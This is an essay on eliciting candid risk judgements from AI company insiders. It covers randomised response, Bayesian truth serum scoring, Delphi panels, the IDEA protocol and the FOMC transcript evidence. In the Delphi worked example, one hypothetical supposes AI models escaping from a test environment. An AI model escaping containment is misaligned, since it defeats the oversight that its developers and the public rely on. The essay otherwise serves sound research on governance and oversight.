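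Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, created a situation in which they could check people's answers. They paid people on an online job platform to play one of two dice games, with a $2 bonus for winning, and analysed 6,152 players. In one game, players had to predict a roll but kept the prediction to themselves, so they could cheat without being caught. Since an honest player wins one time in six, the researchers could still estimate that about 25% cheated. In the other game, players had to roll a six, and the researchers recorded the rolls and found that about 5% cheated.

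They then asked the players whether they had been honest, either directly or through one of three kinds of randomised response. One was the crosswise model, which pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the respondent's mother was born in January or February. The respondent says only whether the two answers are the same or different.

In the prediction game, 10% of cheats confessed when asked directly, compared with almost 30% under the crosswise model. But the crosswise model also made about 11% of honest players look like cheats. In the game with recorded rolls, it made 12% of them look like cheats and overestimated cheating by about 8 percentage points. Another version told some players to tick "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. The estimated share of cheats among honest players was below zero, evidently because some players ticked "no" when told to tick "yes".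 None of the three methods classified players more accurately than the direct question.

Random answers would explain false positives like those in the crosswise model. In both that model and Warner's, someone who picks an answer at random counts on average as half a witness. If nobody in a group of 300 insiders had seen a result withheld, but 60 of them answered at random, the estimate would be about 30 witnesses. *Nothing but the truth?* used the crosswise model to ask about crossing the road against the lights in front of children. It also warns that random answers inflate estimates most when the true share is close to zero.

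Researchers still disagree about how much random answers explain the crosswise model's high estimates. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) argue against this explanation in *More than random responding*, while *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) proposes a correction.

Randomised response did much better in Mississippi. In 2011 the state's voters rejected an amendment declaring that life begins at conception, although a poll the day before had suggested it would pass. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, telephoned people who had voted in that election and compared their answers with the official results in 19 counties. In those counties, 65.3% had voted against the amendment, but only about 30% of respondents said they had when asked directly.

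For randomised response, people tossed a coin and said "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted for the amendment. Of those who answered, 31.6% said "no". Half of the people who had voted against should have tossed heads and said "yes", so doubling the 31.6% gives an estimate of 63% for the vote against. The list experiment, with 1,352 people, gave an estimate of 43.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 57% that did not include the true figure. A further test suggested that adding the amendment to the list had changed how people answered the other items.

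The success of randomised response in Mississippi is hard to interpret. Voting against the amendment was the embarrassing choice, but the coin did not protect people who answered "no", because only someone who had not voted for the amendment could truthfully give that answer. People may therefore have felt safer than they were. Some also seem not to have followed the instructions, since 65% of those who disclosed an earlier practice toss reported heads. And because Rosenfeld and colleagues knew only the county totals, they could not rule out errors that cancelled each other. Errors did cancel in the prediction game, where the crosswise model came closest to the true share of cheats partly because it counted honest players as cheats.

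The setting may explain some of the difference between the two studies. The Mississippi voters were talking to an interviewer and had a practice round, while the dice players were alone and anonymous online, so they had less fear for randomised response to reduce. Many insiders work with probability and might follow the instructions better than either group, though nobody has shown that they would trust the method.

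### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The economist Drazen Prelec took a different approach in 2004 with a scoring rule called the Bayesian truth serum. It doesn't disguise anyone's answer, but gives people a reason to be honest even if nobody can check what they say. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then scores

ln(actual share who gave it / average predicted share)

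where ln is the natural logarithm and the average is a geometric mean. An answer earns points if it is more common than the respondents collectively predicted. Respondents also earn a separate score for their predictions. It is the sum, over all the answers, of actual share × ln(own predicted share / actual share), which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Honest answers can score higher because people learn something about others from their own experience. Suppose all insiders start out thinking it equally likely that 40% or 10% of them have seen a test result withheld. Someone who has seen it happen now puts the probability of the 40% case at 80%, and predicts that 34% of insiders will say "yes". Someone who hasn't puts that probability at 40%, and predicts 22%. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

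| | If 40% are witnesses | If 10% are witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted share of "yes" | 26% | 23% |
| Score for "yes" | +0.42 | −0.83 |
| Score for "no" | −0.20 | +0.16 |

A witness expects to score 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83, or about +0.17, for answering "yes", and −0.12 for "no". A non-witness expects −0.33 for "yes" and +0.02 for "no", so both expect to score higher by telling the truth.

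The argument assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have seen, although the organiser doesn't need to know what those beliefs are. It also assumes that they update those beliefs correctly and that the sample is large enough that one answer barely moves the averages. Above all, each person has to expect the others to be honest. If 300 insiders predicted on average that 26% would say "yes", but all the witnesses except one said "no" out of fear, the honest one would score ln((1/300)/0.26), or about −4.4.

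### What psychologists admitted

In a study published in 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tested the scoring rule on people with reason to hide their answers. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities and asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. Of those emailed, 2,155 responded, though a third of them didn't finish. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay people for their scores. Instead, they promised one group a charity donation that would be larger if their answers scored as more truthful. The other group's donation didn't depend on their answers. The table shows admission rates for five of the practices.

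| Practice | Ordinary donation | Donation tied to truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything the study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Not reporting all the experimental conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the hoped-for result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

After correcting for the ten comparisons, only the increases for unexpected findings and early stopping were statistically significant. Admissions of falsifying data nearly tripled, but so few people admitted it that the increase could be chance (p = 0.07). The incentive tended to have more effect on practices that people found harder to defend, as one would expect if it reduced lying. But the researchers didn't explain the formula to the psychologists. They only said that it rewarded honesty and gave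 them a link to the published article, so the request to be truthful may have mattered as much as the reward. The researchers also had no record of what the psychologists had done, so they had to assume that higher figures were more accurate.

The questions are open to criticism. Some of the practices can be legitimate. For instance, a psychologist might leave out one of two measures because both showed the same thing. A "yes" also doesn't distinguish someone who did something once from someone who does it in every study. In a smaller survey of 133 researchers at a conference, the team offered a choice of frequencies, and 64% of those who admitted a practice said they had done it once or twice. People given that choice admitted to an average of 6.0 out of 25 practices, compared with 3.8 for those who could only say yes or no. A survey that asked insiders whether they had "ever seen a result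 withheld" would have the same problems, since companies sometimes have good reasons to withhold a result.

### What a few hundred insiders could tell

With 300 insiders, Warner's cards could measure something common but not something rare. If 30% had seen a result withheld, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, compared with 5 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. If only 5% had seen it, the margin would be about 10 points, too wide to distinguish 5% from zero. If 100 of the insiders came from each of three companies, two companies would have to differ by about 27 points before the difference was clear.

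An organiser would struggle even to test whether the cards helped. If half the 300 used them and the other half answered directly, the two results would have to differ by about 17 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true share were 30%, more than half of the witnesses would have to deny what they witnessed when asked directly to produce a gap that large. A list experiment is even less precise and seems a poor choice for a group this small.

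Both methods suit yes-or-no facts that the respondent knows, such as whether they have seen a result withheld. Even then, the methods estimate the number of witnesses, not the number of incidents. If 90 out of 300 people have seen a result withheld, they may all be thinking of the same one. The estimate would give an assessor reason to ask the company for its records, but it wouldn't identify which ones to ask for.

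Randomised response techniques are less suitable for estimates of risk. The organiser could ask whether someone puts the chance of a serious accident above 10%, but would need more questions to distinguish 11% from 60%, and each would reveal a little more about the respondent. Versions for numerical answers mostly add random noise or multiply by it, as Nayak, Adeshiyan and Zhang (2016) note in *A Concise Theory of Randomized Response Techniques for Privacy and Confidentiality Protection*. These can preserve the average, but they still leave out the reasons behind an estimate.

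The Bayesian truth serum can score opinions as well as facts and, unlike a forecasting contest, doesn't need a later outcome to score them against. But engineers at different companies may not start from the same beliefs, since each mainly sees what happens at their own. A small payment or charity donation also wouldn't do much to encourage honesty from an engineer who might lose $3 million in equity, so the survey would still depend on ordinary anonymity.

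Asking for predictions about others may be more useful than the scoring. John and colleagues also asked the psychologists how many of their peers had engaged in each practice, and how many of those would admit it. By combining these guesses with the admissions, they estimated that about 9% had falsified data, although only 1.7% of the group with the truthfulness incentive admitted it. An insider can say that many colleagues have seen results withheld without saying that they have seen it themselves. However, these guesses may rest on gossip, and a false story that most insiders have heard would skew their guesses in the same direction.

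## Do anonymous groups and Delphi panels judge more accurately?

Delphi panels tend to judge somewhat more accurately than ordinary meetings, but hiding the members' names probably explains little of the difference. Experts who judge a risk together can correct one another's mistakes, but they may also hold back views they would give if each filled in a form alone, for example because the head of the lab has just said the opposite. Researchers can measure a group's accuracy more easily than its candour because they can check its answers against known facts or later events.

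### Hiding names and changing nothing else

Some organisations hold meetings using software that lets people type comments and vote without giving their names. In 2000 the psychologists Tom Postmes and Martin Lea ran six meta-analyses of 12 independent studies of such systems, covering several measures of performance. They found no sign that anonymity made groups perform better. Its only reliable effect was that people contributed more, especially criticism. Postmes and Lea concluded that a group's performance depends on its norms and social setting as well as on whether the software hides names.

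More criticism is useful if the organiser's main worry is that insiders keep their doubts to themselves, but it doesn't improve an estimate until someone works out which objections are right.

Conference peer reviewers resemble AI company staff more than most experimental subjects do, because they judge technical work alongside people who may one day decide whether to hire them. *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a 2022 conference on uncertainty in AI, where reviewers first score a paper on their own and then discuss it in a typed forum. The team randomly divided 701 papers and their reviewers into two groups and showed reviewers one another's names in only one group.

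| | Names hidden | Names shown |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per reviewer for each paper | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Posts by senior reviewers | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Posts by junior reviewers | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Decision closest to a senior reviewer's first score | 40% | 50% |
| Decision closest to a junior reviewer's first score | 29% | 25% |
| Politeness of posts, from 1 to 5 | 3.73 | 3.71 |

The difference in the number of posts is borderline significant (p = 0.051), and the share of reviewers who posted anything hardly changed. The extra posts came from senior reviewers, while junior reviewers wrote about as much either way. Senior reviewers' opinions carried less weight when they were anonymous (p = 0.04). An AI model's politeness ratings showed no difference, although conference organisers had worried that anonymous reviewers would be ruder.

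Rastogi and colleagues could not test whether the decisions got better, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. If senior reviewers are better judges, reducing their influence might have made the decisions worse. The reviewers were anonymous only to one another. In both groups, the more senior researcher who decided on each paper could see their names, so they were still accountable to that researcher.

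In a survey afterwards, 12 of 167 respondents said they had encountered dishonest behaviour because reviewers could see one another's names. Some described reviewers who told a paper's authors who their fellow reviewers were, so the authors could press them for a good review. A panel of AI insiders would face a similar danger if one member told an employer what a colleague had said.

### How a Delphi panel works

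The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, developed Delphi in the 1950s. In an early exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions production by a set amount. Belton, Wright and colleagues note in *Delphi with feedback of rationales* that governments in Japan and South Korea have since run Delphi surveys of technology with thousands of participants. In 2026, researchers applied the method to AI risks.

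RAND developed the Delphi method to get the combined knowledge of a committee without its personal and political conflicts. In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright (2001) name four features that every Delphi has: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary.

1. The organiser asks the panel an open question, such as which kinds of AI accident are most likely, and turns the replies into a questionnaire. Many organisers skip this round and write the questions themselves.
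2. Each member privately gives a numerical estimate for every question.
3. The organiser sends everyone the median estimate and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.
4. Members may change their estimates. The organiser asks those outside the middle half to explain why they disagree with most of the panel, and circulates the explanations without names.
5. The organiser repeats this until the answers stop changing much, then reports the mean or median of the final round.

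Rowe and Wright suggest a panel of 5 to 20 people and about three rounds of estimates. Evidence on the number of rounds is limited. One experiment found that quality improved up to the fourth round, and another found that accuracy improved up to the third and then declined.

Delphi's "anonymity" usually means that panel members can't tell who gave which answer. The organiser generally can, because they have to send each member their own earlier estimate and chase up missing replies. Most Delphi panels are therefore confidential rather than strictly anonymous.

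### How a panel can agree and still be wrong

Suppose five experts estimate the chance of a serious accident at an AI company. The organiser shows them the median of 10%, and they revise their estimates.

| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2% | 4% |
| Expert B | 5% | 8% |
| Expert C | 10% | 10% |
| Expert D | 20% | 15% |
| Expert E | 60% | 40% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 19.4% | 15.4% |
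| Gap between highest and lowest | 58 points | 36 points |

The experts now agree more closely, although they have learned only what the others think. If E was mistaken, the mean has improved. But if E alone has seen the company's models escape from a test environment, and the true risk is 60%, the median is still 50 points too low, the mean has moved four points further from the truth, and E has lowered a correct estimate by 20 points. A reader who sees only the final round would probably trust the panel more, because its members seem to agree.

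A panel can also become more accurate between rounds. According to one theory, panellists who know the subject keep their estimates, while those who know less move towards the average. If E stays at 60% and the other four each move halfway to the first-round mean of 19.4%, the new mean is 23.5%, which is closer to E's estimate. Rowe and Wright found some support for this theory in a 1996 experiment, in which the panellists who were more accurate at the start changed their estimates less.

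The result also depends on which average the organiser sends out. If the organiser sends out the median of 10% and the same four people move halfway towards it, the mean rises only from 19.4% to 19.7% and the median stays at 10%. One well-informed person on a panel of five has almost no influence on the median, however firmly they stick to their estimate.

E could do more by telling the others about the escapes, but that might break E's contract or reveal who E is.

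### The record against meetings and averages

Rowe and Wright counted the results of experiments comparing Delphi with other ways of using a group. Delphi was more accurate than a traditional meeting in five studies and less accurate in one. They also report one tie in their summary, but two ties and one mixed result in their fuller account. In the mixed study, Delphi was more accurate on facts from an almanac but less accurate on forecasts. Compared with a plain average of separate estimates, Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two.

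A tally like this ignores how large each difference was. If Delphi and meetings were equally good and each comparison were a coin toss, Delphi would win at least five out of six about 11% of the time. A result of 12 to two would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. But only five of those 12 studies found a statistically significant improvement over the rounds, and two of the five may have analysed the same data. Another five found Delphi ahead more often than not, or by a margin that could be chance. The remaining two found it ahead only under certain conditions. In one of these two studies, panels got better at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would, and many questions about AI accidents are about whether something will happen.

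Most participants in these experiments were students, and many of the questions were trivia. Someone who doesn't know how wide Jupiter is may sensibly move towards the panel's average, but that average consists of other people's guesses. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter. In a 1971 study of computing company staff and naval personnel, panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own field and less accurate on others.

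Experimenters also tended to simplify the Delphi method, often by sending out averages without explanations. Rowe and Wright argue that a simplified version is a poor test of the method. They also warn that the meetings in these experiments were poor imitations of real ones. Members of a real committee care about the result and have some idea of which colleagues to believe, so real meetings may do better than the experimental ones did.

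In *Delphi Critique* (1975), Harold Sackman of RAND argued that Delphi studies ignored the normal standards for questionnaires and experiments and treated agreement as truth. He also thought that anonymity let experts give hasty answers that nobody would hold them to. He wanted organisations to stop using the method until someone had shown that it worked.

Defenders replied that people had used Delphi badly. Harold Linstone and Murray Turoff, who edited a handbook on the method in the same year, thought it looked so simple that people without the necessary skills tried to run it. That is a fair answer to complaints about ambiguous questions, and later experiments were generally better designed. But it is less convincing as a general defence, because if every poor result counts as bad execution, no experiment could show that the method fails. It also doesn't answer the point about accountability,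 because better wording doesn't make an unnamed expert take more care. Lelkes and colleagues later found that complete anonymity made students answer more carelessly.

### A direct comparison of four methods

Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, left out two papers that did not test numerical estimates, which reduced the five-to-one record against meetings to three to one, with two ties. They then ran an experiment with 227 students in 44 small groups. Each group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

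Each group of students used one of four methods. Some groups simply met and agreed on answers. In a *nominal group*, members write down estimates alone, discuss them face to face, and then give new estimates alone, which the organiser combines. The Delphi groups worked at separate computers for two rounds and could see one another's estimates and comments without names. In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts whose value depends on the right answer, and the final price serves as the group's estimate.

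| Method | Could members see who said what? | How did members share reasons? | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | No | In writing | 5.6 points |
| Nominal group | Yes | Aloud | 5.9 points |
| Prediction market | No | Not at all | 7.1 points |
| Ordinary meeting | Yes | Aloud | 7.2 points |

The two anonymous methods ranked first and third for accuracy, but with only 11 groups per method, the overall differences could be due to chance. The two most accurate methods both let members share reasons and then give a private final estimate. Delphi was the only method significantly more accurate overall than a plain average of the members' earlier estimates.

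Anonymity had little chance to improve judgements in this experiment, because the students had no boss in the room and no reason to hide what they thought about the American population in 2000. They also had much the same general knowledge, so they had little to learn from one another. Graefe and Armstrong expected meetings to do worse in organisations with a hierarchy, or where each expert knows something different, and both conditions apply to AI companies.

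The students' opinions of the methods were a poor guide to accuracy. They rated ordinary meetings as more cooperative and satisfying than Delphi, but had the least confidence in the answers those meetings produced. The Delphi groups perceived the most disagreement and had the most confidence in their answers. An organiser who asks insiders whether they enjoyed a discussion will learn little about whether its conclusions were right.

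### Why reasons help more than averages

Panel members who see only the group's average learn that others disagree but not why. They can follow the majority or ignore it, and neither choice depends on who is right. If they also see others' reasons, they can check them. For example, if one engineer says that a safety filter failed in tests and another knows that the company has since replaced it, both can adjust their estimates.

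In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright had people make forecasts and then make them again. Some got no feedback in between, some saw the group's means and medians, and others saw the members' reasons but no averages. The people who saw reasons improved the most. They changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer. Those who saw only averages made larger changes, which didn't tend to improve accuracy.

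Other experiments compared Delphi panels with people who revised their estimates repeatedly without feedback. The feedback either made no difference or made the estimates less accurate. In most of these studies, panellists saw only averages, so the results are stronger evidence against exchanging numbers alone than against Delphi as RAND designed it. Rowe and Wright recommend asking every member for reasons, including those whose estimates are near the middle, because two people can give the same number for different reasons.

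Reasons don't always have much effect, though. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, asked 252 people recruited online to make ten yes-or-no forecasts about current events, such as whether China and the United States would resume trade talks. Participants then read six to 18 earlier answers from other people, each with a reason. The researchers always chose the answers so that two thirds contradicted the participant's own forecast.

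People changed just over one in ten of their answers at most, and the changes reduced accuracy about as often as they improved it. On one question, clearly more changes reduced accuracy than improved it. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness were more likely to change their answers, but people who had been less confident in their forecasts were not.

Bolger and colleagues note that members of real Delphi panels usually change their answers more than the participants in this experiment did. A yes-or-no question also leaves no room for small changes, such as moving a probability estimate from 10% to 15%. The participants weren't experts, so the reasons they read may have contained little that was new to them. For a panel of insiders, the experiment suggests that people may not change their minds even when a majority disagrees with them and gives plausible arguments, and that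 those arguments may be wrong.

Long lists of reasons don't seem to tire people. Belton and colleagues asked participants in the same experiment how demanding the task was. The median rating was 53 out of 100, slightly below a typical figure for playing a video game, and it didn't rise significantly with the number of answers people had to read. But in the largest groups, people found the task harder when the reasons varied more.

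### Who drops out

Delphi panels lose members between rounds. Belton and colleagues cite Humphrey-Murto and de Wit, who argue that dissenters are more likely to drop out when many members leave. If expert E in the example leaves after the first round, the mean of the remaining first-round estimates is about 9% instead of 19%. The panel would appear less worried and more united, although nobody has changed their mind.

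Insiders may have an extra reason to leave the panel. An engineer who learns that their estimate is six times the median may fear that a colleague will guess whose it is. A classical Delphi would add to the pressure to leave by asking the engineer to explain the estimate.

People who drop out of a panel aren't always dissenters. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of the Great Barrier Reef in which 18 of 76 participants withdrew after the first round, mostly because they were too busy. The researchers had kept the first-round estimates, so they could check that those participants had been no less accurate than anyone else. If an organiser publishes the first-round distribution, including the answers of people who later left, readers can see whether panellists changed their minds or dissenters dropped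 out.

### Talking between private estimates

Nominal groups offer the best available comparison for judging the value of anonymity in Delphi. Rowe and Wright say that face-to-face discussion may be the only important difference between the two methods. They list two studies in which nominal groups did better, three with no notable difference and one in which Delphi did better. If hiding names from other members greatly improved accuracy, Delphi should have done better more often. But talking face to face also lets people ask at once what someone meant, which could make up for any accuracy lost without anonymity.

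The *IDEA protocol* (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a more recent method that also puts a discussion between two private estimates. In the Great Barrier Reef study, Hemming and colleagues asked people 14 questions about future events, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey of one reef would find. For each question, participants gave a lowest and a highest value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two limits.

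Because experts chose their own confidence levels, the team converted every range to an 80% range before comparing them. Suppose an expert's best guess for a risk is 10%, and they are 50% confident that it lies between 5% and 20%. The organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/50, or 1.6, which gives a range from 2% to 26%. Experts who find that range too wide or too narrow can change it in the next round.

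The team then randomly divided participants into eight groups and sent each group its members' estimates without names. For ten days, people sent comments to an organiser, who circulated them by email. Participants did not have to agree. The organiser asked people with high or low estimates to explain their reasoning. Everyone then gave a final private estimate, and the team averaged the estimates within each group.

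Six of the eight groups became more accurate after the discussion and two became slightly less so. Some of the largest individual improvements came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant had predicted 60 starfish, realised the mistake during the discussion, and changed the estimate to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Similar misunderstandings could easily occur on a panel about AI, where one person may take "serious accident" to mean deaths and another a costly data breach. However, the study had no control group of people who revised their estimates without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering alone.

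Other tests of IDEA have had mixed results. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) used it to forecast geopolitical events and reported that it performed well compared with both a plain average and a prediction market. Discussion could reduce accuracy if it led participants to share the same mistakes. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* checked for this using data on geopolitical events, and concluded that discussion made the estimates only modestly less independent and that greater accuracy made up for it.

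Researchers have also used IDEA to predict whether published social science findings would hold up when the studies were repeated. In an early test, *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, groups were right 84% of the time. Results were weaker in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), which covers 29 repeated studies, 19 of which confirmed the original finding. Experienced participants classified 61% of the claims correctly and beginners 69%. Predicting that every finding would be confirmed would have been right 66% of the time.

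*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability* checked predictions against 37 repeated studies. IDEA groups were right 68% of the time, and a system based on prediction markets was right 73% of the time. The two were equally good at ranking claims by how likely they were to replicate. Even a careful procedure can't get much useful information from a panel whose members know little about the outcome.

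### How much comes from anonymity?

Much of the benefit of a panel seems to come from averaging, which needs neither anonymity nor a second round. In the first round of the Great Barrier Reef study, the typical individual had an error score of 0.042 (lower is better), while the typical group average scored about 0.031. After discussion, the typical group scored 0.027. Averaging produced roughly three quarters of the total improvement, and feedback, discussion and second thoughts produced the rest. Names were hidden in both rounds, so these figures don't show whether anonymity helped.

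Repeating the question helps somewhat, since people sometimes notice their own mistakes. Feedback helps more if it includes reasons, and may do harm if it gives only averages. Of Delphi's four features, anonymity among members has the weakest support. Hiding names in group software didn't improve performance, and Delphi doesn't reliably outperform nominal groups, whose members talk face to face. In the peer-review trial, hiding names reduced senior people's influence, but nobody could tell whether this improved decisions.

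Like the survey trials, almost all of these experiments tested people who had little reason to hide what they thought. A good argument can correct a shared error if someone on the panel knows better, but anonymity mainly makes people less likely to shade their answers. Students estimating how many Americans are over 65 have no reason to do that, so hiding their names could hardly make them more accurate.

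Even if anonymity makes an engineer with unvested equity more candid, the panel's result may not show it. Suppose one of five experts believes the risk is 60% but would say 20% if the others could see who was speaking. With names shown, the first-round estimates would be 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 20%, with a mean of 11.4%. With names hidden, that expert says 60% and the mean rises to 19.4%, but the median stays at 10%. An organiser who reports only the median would therefore hide the difference that anonymity made. Publishing all five estimates without names would show that someone on the panel thinks the risk is far higher than the others do.

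## Do closed meetings produce franker and better discussion?

Closing a meeting to the public probably makes people slightly more willing to disagree aloud, but it may also make them prepare less. The best evidence comes from the committee that sets US interest rates. One estimate suggests that its members gave better advice once they knew their words would become public.

A closed meeting offers nervous insiders less protection than a Delphi panel, because everyone present can see who is speaking. Its organiser can only limit what people outside the room find out, and when.

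### Degrees of closure

| Arrangement | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|
| Secret meeting | Nothing, or only the decision |
| Non-attribution | What people said, as participants retell it, but not who said it |
| Minutes without names | What people said, as an official summarises it |
| Delayed transcript | Who said what, but only years later |

When participants may repeat what was said but not who said it, outsiders may hear several versions of the same discussion. When minutes are kept, one official decides what to include and can leave out an awkward objection. Only a delayed transcript holds named speakers accountable for what they said, and they may have changed jobs by the time it is released.

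### The Chatham House Rule

The best-known non-attribution rule is the Chatham House Rule, which Chatham House, a foreign affairs institute in London, formally adopted in 1927, according to its *Our history*. Powerbase's *Chatham House Rule*, a page on a campaigners' wiki, dates later revisions to 1992 and 2002. Under Chatham House's current wording, participants "are free to use the information received" but may reveal neither "the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)", nor those of any other participant. An older explanatory note from Chatham House also barred participants from saying that they had heard the information at one of its meetings.

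The Chatham House Rule covers people who attended and said nothing, so an organiser who follows it strictly can't publish a list of participants without their permission. But it lets everyone present repeat what they heard. If an engineer mentions an unpublished test result and others repeat it, the company may be able to work out who knew. Chatham House holds some events "off the record" when the Rule isn't strict enough.

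Chatham House says the Rule helps create a trusted environment, but its explanation cites no measurement of how much more openly people speak. A researcher could measure this by asking people for their views privately, randomly assigning those people to meetings with or without the Rule, and comparing how closely each group's remarks matched their private views. The Federal Reserve studies come closest to such a test, but they concern transcripts published after a delay, not the Rule.

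### Why an audience can distort advice

Economists who study committees assume that members want outsiders to think them competent, because their next job may depend on it. In 2005 Andrea Prat showed that this gives advisers a reason to get their advice right if outsiders can see how it turned out, but a reason to say whatever a competent person would be expected to say if outsiders see only the advice.

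Suppose a company asks an adviser whether a new model is safe to release. Everyone starts out 80% sure that it is. Half of all advisers are experts who can always tell, and the other half rely on a test that is right 85% of the time. An adviser who relies on the test gets a bad result, which raises the chance that the model is dangerous to 59%, so the honest answer is now "dangerous". The table shows how likely observers would think it is that the adviser is an expert after each answer, assuming they expect everyone to answer honestly. The second row averages over what the adviser thinks may happen.

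| What observers see | Adviser says "dangerous" | Adviser says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the advice | 41% | 53% |
| The advice and how the model turned out | 32% | 22% |

Observers who see only the advice know that most models are safe and that experts never raise false alarms, so they suspect that a warning is a non-expert's mistake. An adviser who cares only about reputation will therefore say a model is safe even when they believe it isn't. If observers also learn whether the model was safe, that adviser does better by giving the warning.

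The pressure doesn't lead ordinary advisers to hide every bad result. If it did, only experts would give warnings, and giving one would improve an adviser's reputation. In this example, the incentives balance when ordinary advisers hide about 31% of their bad results.

Outsiders who follow AI companies often see only the advice. If a company shelves a model because its staff thought it dangerous, nobody learns how the model would have behaved in public. Prat's argument therefore somewhat supports keeping individual warnings private, at least until there is an outcome to check them against.

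In a committee, outsiders can also compare the members with one another. If two members disagree, at least one must be wrong, so members who are unsure of their own ability have a reason to present a united front. Gilat Levy showed in 2007 that transparency can instead lead members who know their own ability to take contrarian positions more often (discussed in Hansen, McMahon and Prat, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, 2017). In Levy's model, concern for reputation can distort votes even when members vote in secret (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, 2026).

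In David Stasavage's 2007 model, representatives who speak in public want to show the people back home that they are loyal, rather than competent. If this matters enough to them, their public positions convey nothing about what they know. The same may be true of an AI company's delegate who calls the company's safeguards adequate at a public hearing, since the delegate would probably say so whether or not it was true.

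Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes tested some of these ideas in a laboratory experiment published in 2018. Participants received private information of varying quality, discussed it in committees and voted. They did this either in secret or under one of two levels of transparency, one revealing members' votes and the other revealing their discussion as well. Transparency made committees worse at combining what their members knew, in both discussion and voting, and their error rates differed sharply from those under secrecy. However, members shared more information under transparency than the theory predicted.

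The experimenters gave participants their information, so nobody could prepare better by working harder. The experiment therefore did not test the main argument for openness, which is that people prepare more carefully when they expect an audience.

### The Federal Reserve's natural experiment

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It consists of seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks. Twelve of the nineteen vote at any one time. The committee meets about eight times a year.

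Staff had recorded the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed staff erased the tapes afterwards, and didn't know that typed transcripts had gone into an archive. In 1993 the committee came under pressure to be more open, both from Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House Banking Committee, and because of a series of apparent leaks to the press, according to the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability*. Most members learned about the transcripts on a conference call that October.

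The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and in February 1995 it formally extended this policy to future meetings. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could test that prediction by comparing transcripts from before and after members knew that outsiders would read them.

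A published decision can look much more united than the discussion behind it. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the committee's transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member had spoken against Greenspan's proposed interest rate. In the corrected figures, voting members did so 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3%, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Meade suggests that some members may have kept small disagreements out of the vote to avoid weakening the institution or the chairman.

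*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) uses these records to compare the two periods and finds that members voiced less disagreement with Greenspan after they learned about the transcripts. An earlier working paper (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reports the effect for both the interest rate and the "bias", a signal of where rates might go next.

The economy also changed over those years, and there may be less to disagree about in calmer times. Hansen and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing members at the same meetings. They reasoned that newcomers to the Federal Reserve still had reputations to build and so should react more strongly to publicity than members with long records.

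They used software to sort the words in the transcripts into 40 topics and then found which topics tended to come up when a member disagreed with Greenspan. This let them estimate from each member's speech how likely that member was to dissent. They analysed the two main parts of the meeting separately. Members first give prepared views on the economy, and then respond to the chairman's proposal for interest rates.

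| Change after October 1993 | All members | Newcomers relative to colleagues with 20 more years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited when discussing the economy | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited when discussing interest rates | +45% | +78% |
| Questions asked when discussing interest rates | −29% | −52% |
| Separate remarks when discussing interest rates | −16% | −34% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | −1% (could be chance) | +3.5% |

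Newcomers brought more data and raised a wider range of topics in the first part of the meeting. In the second part they asked fewer questions, covered a narrower range of topics and dissented less. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publicity made members both prepare more and conform more. A member who wants to look competent can prepare for the discussion of the economy weeks ahead, but has to react to the chairman's proposal on the spot, where agreeing is the safest way to avoid looking foolish.

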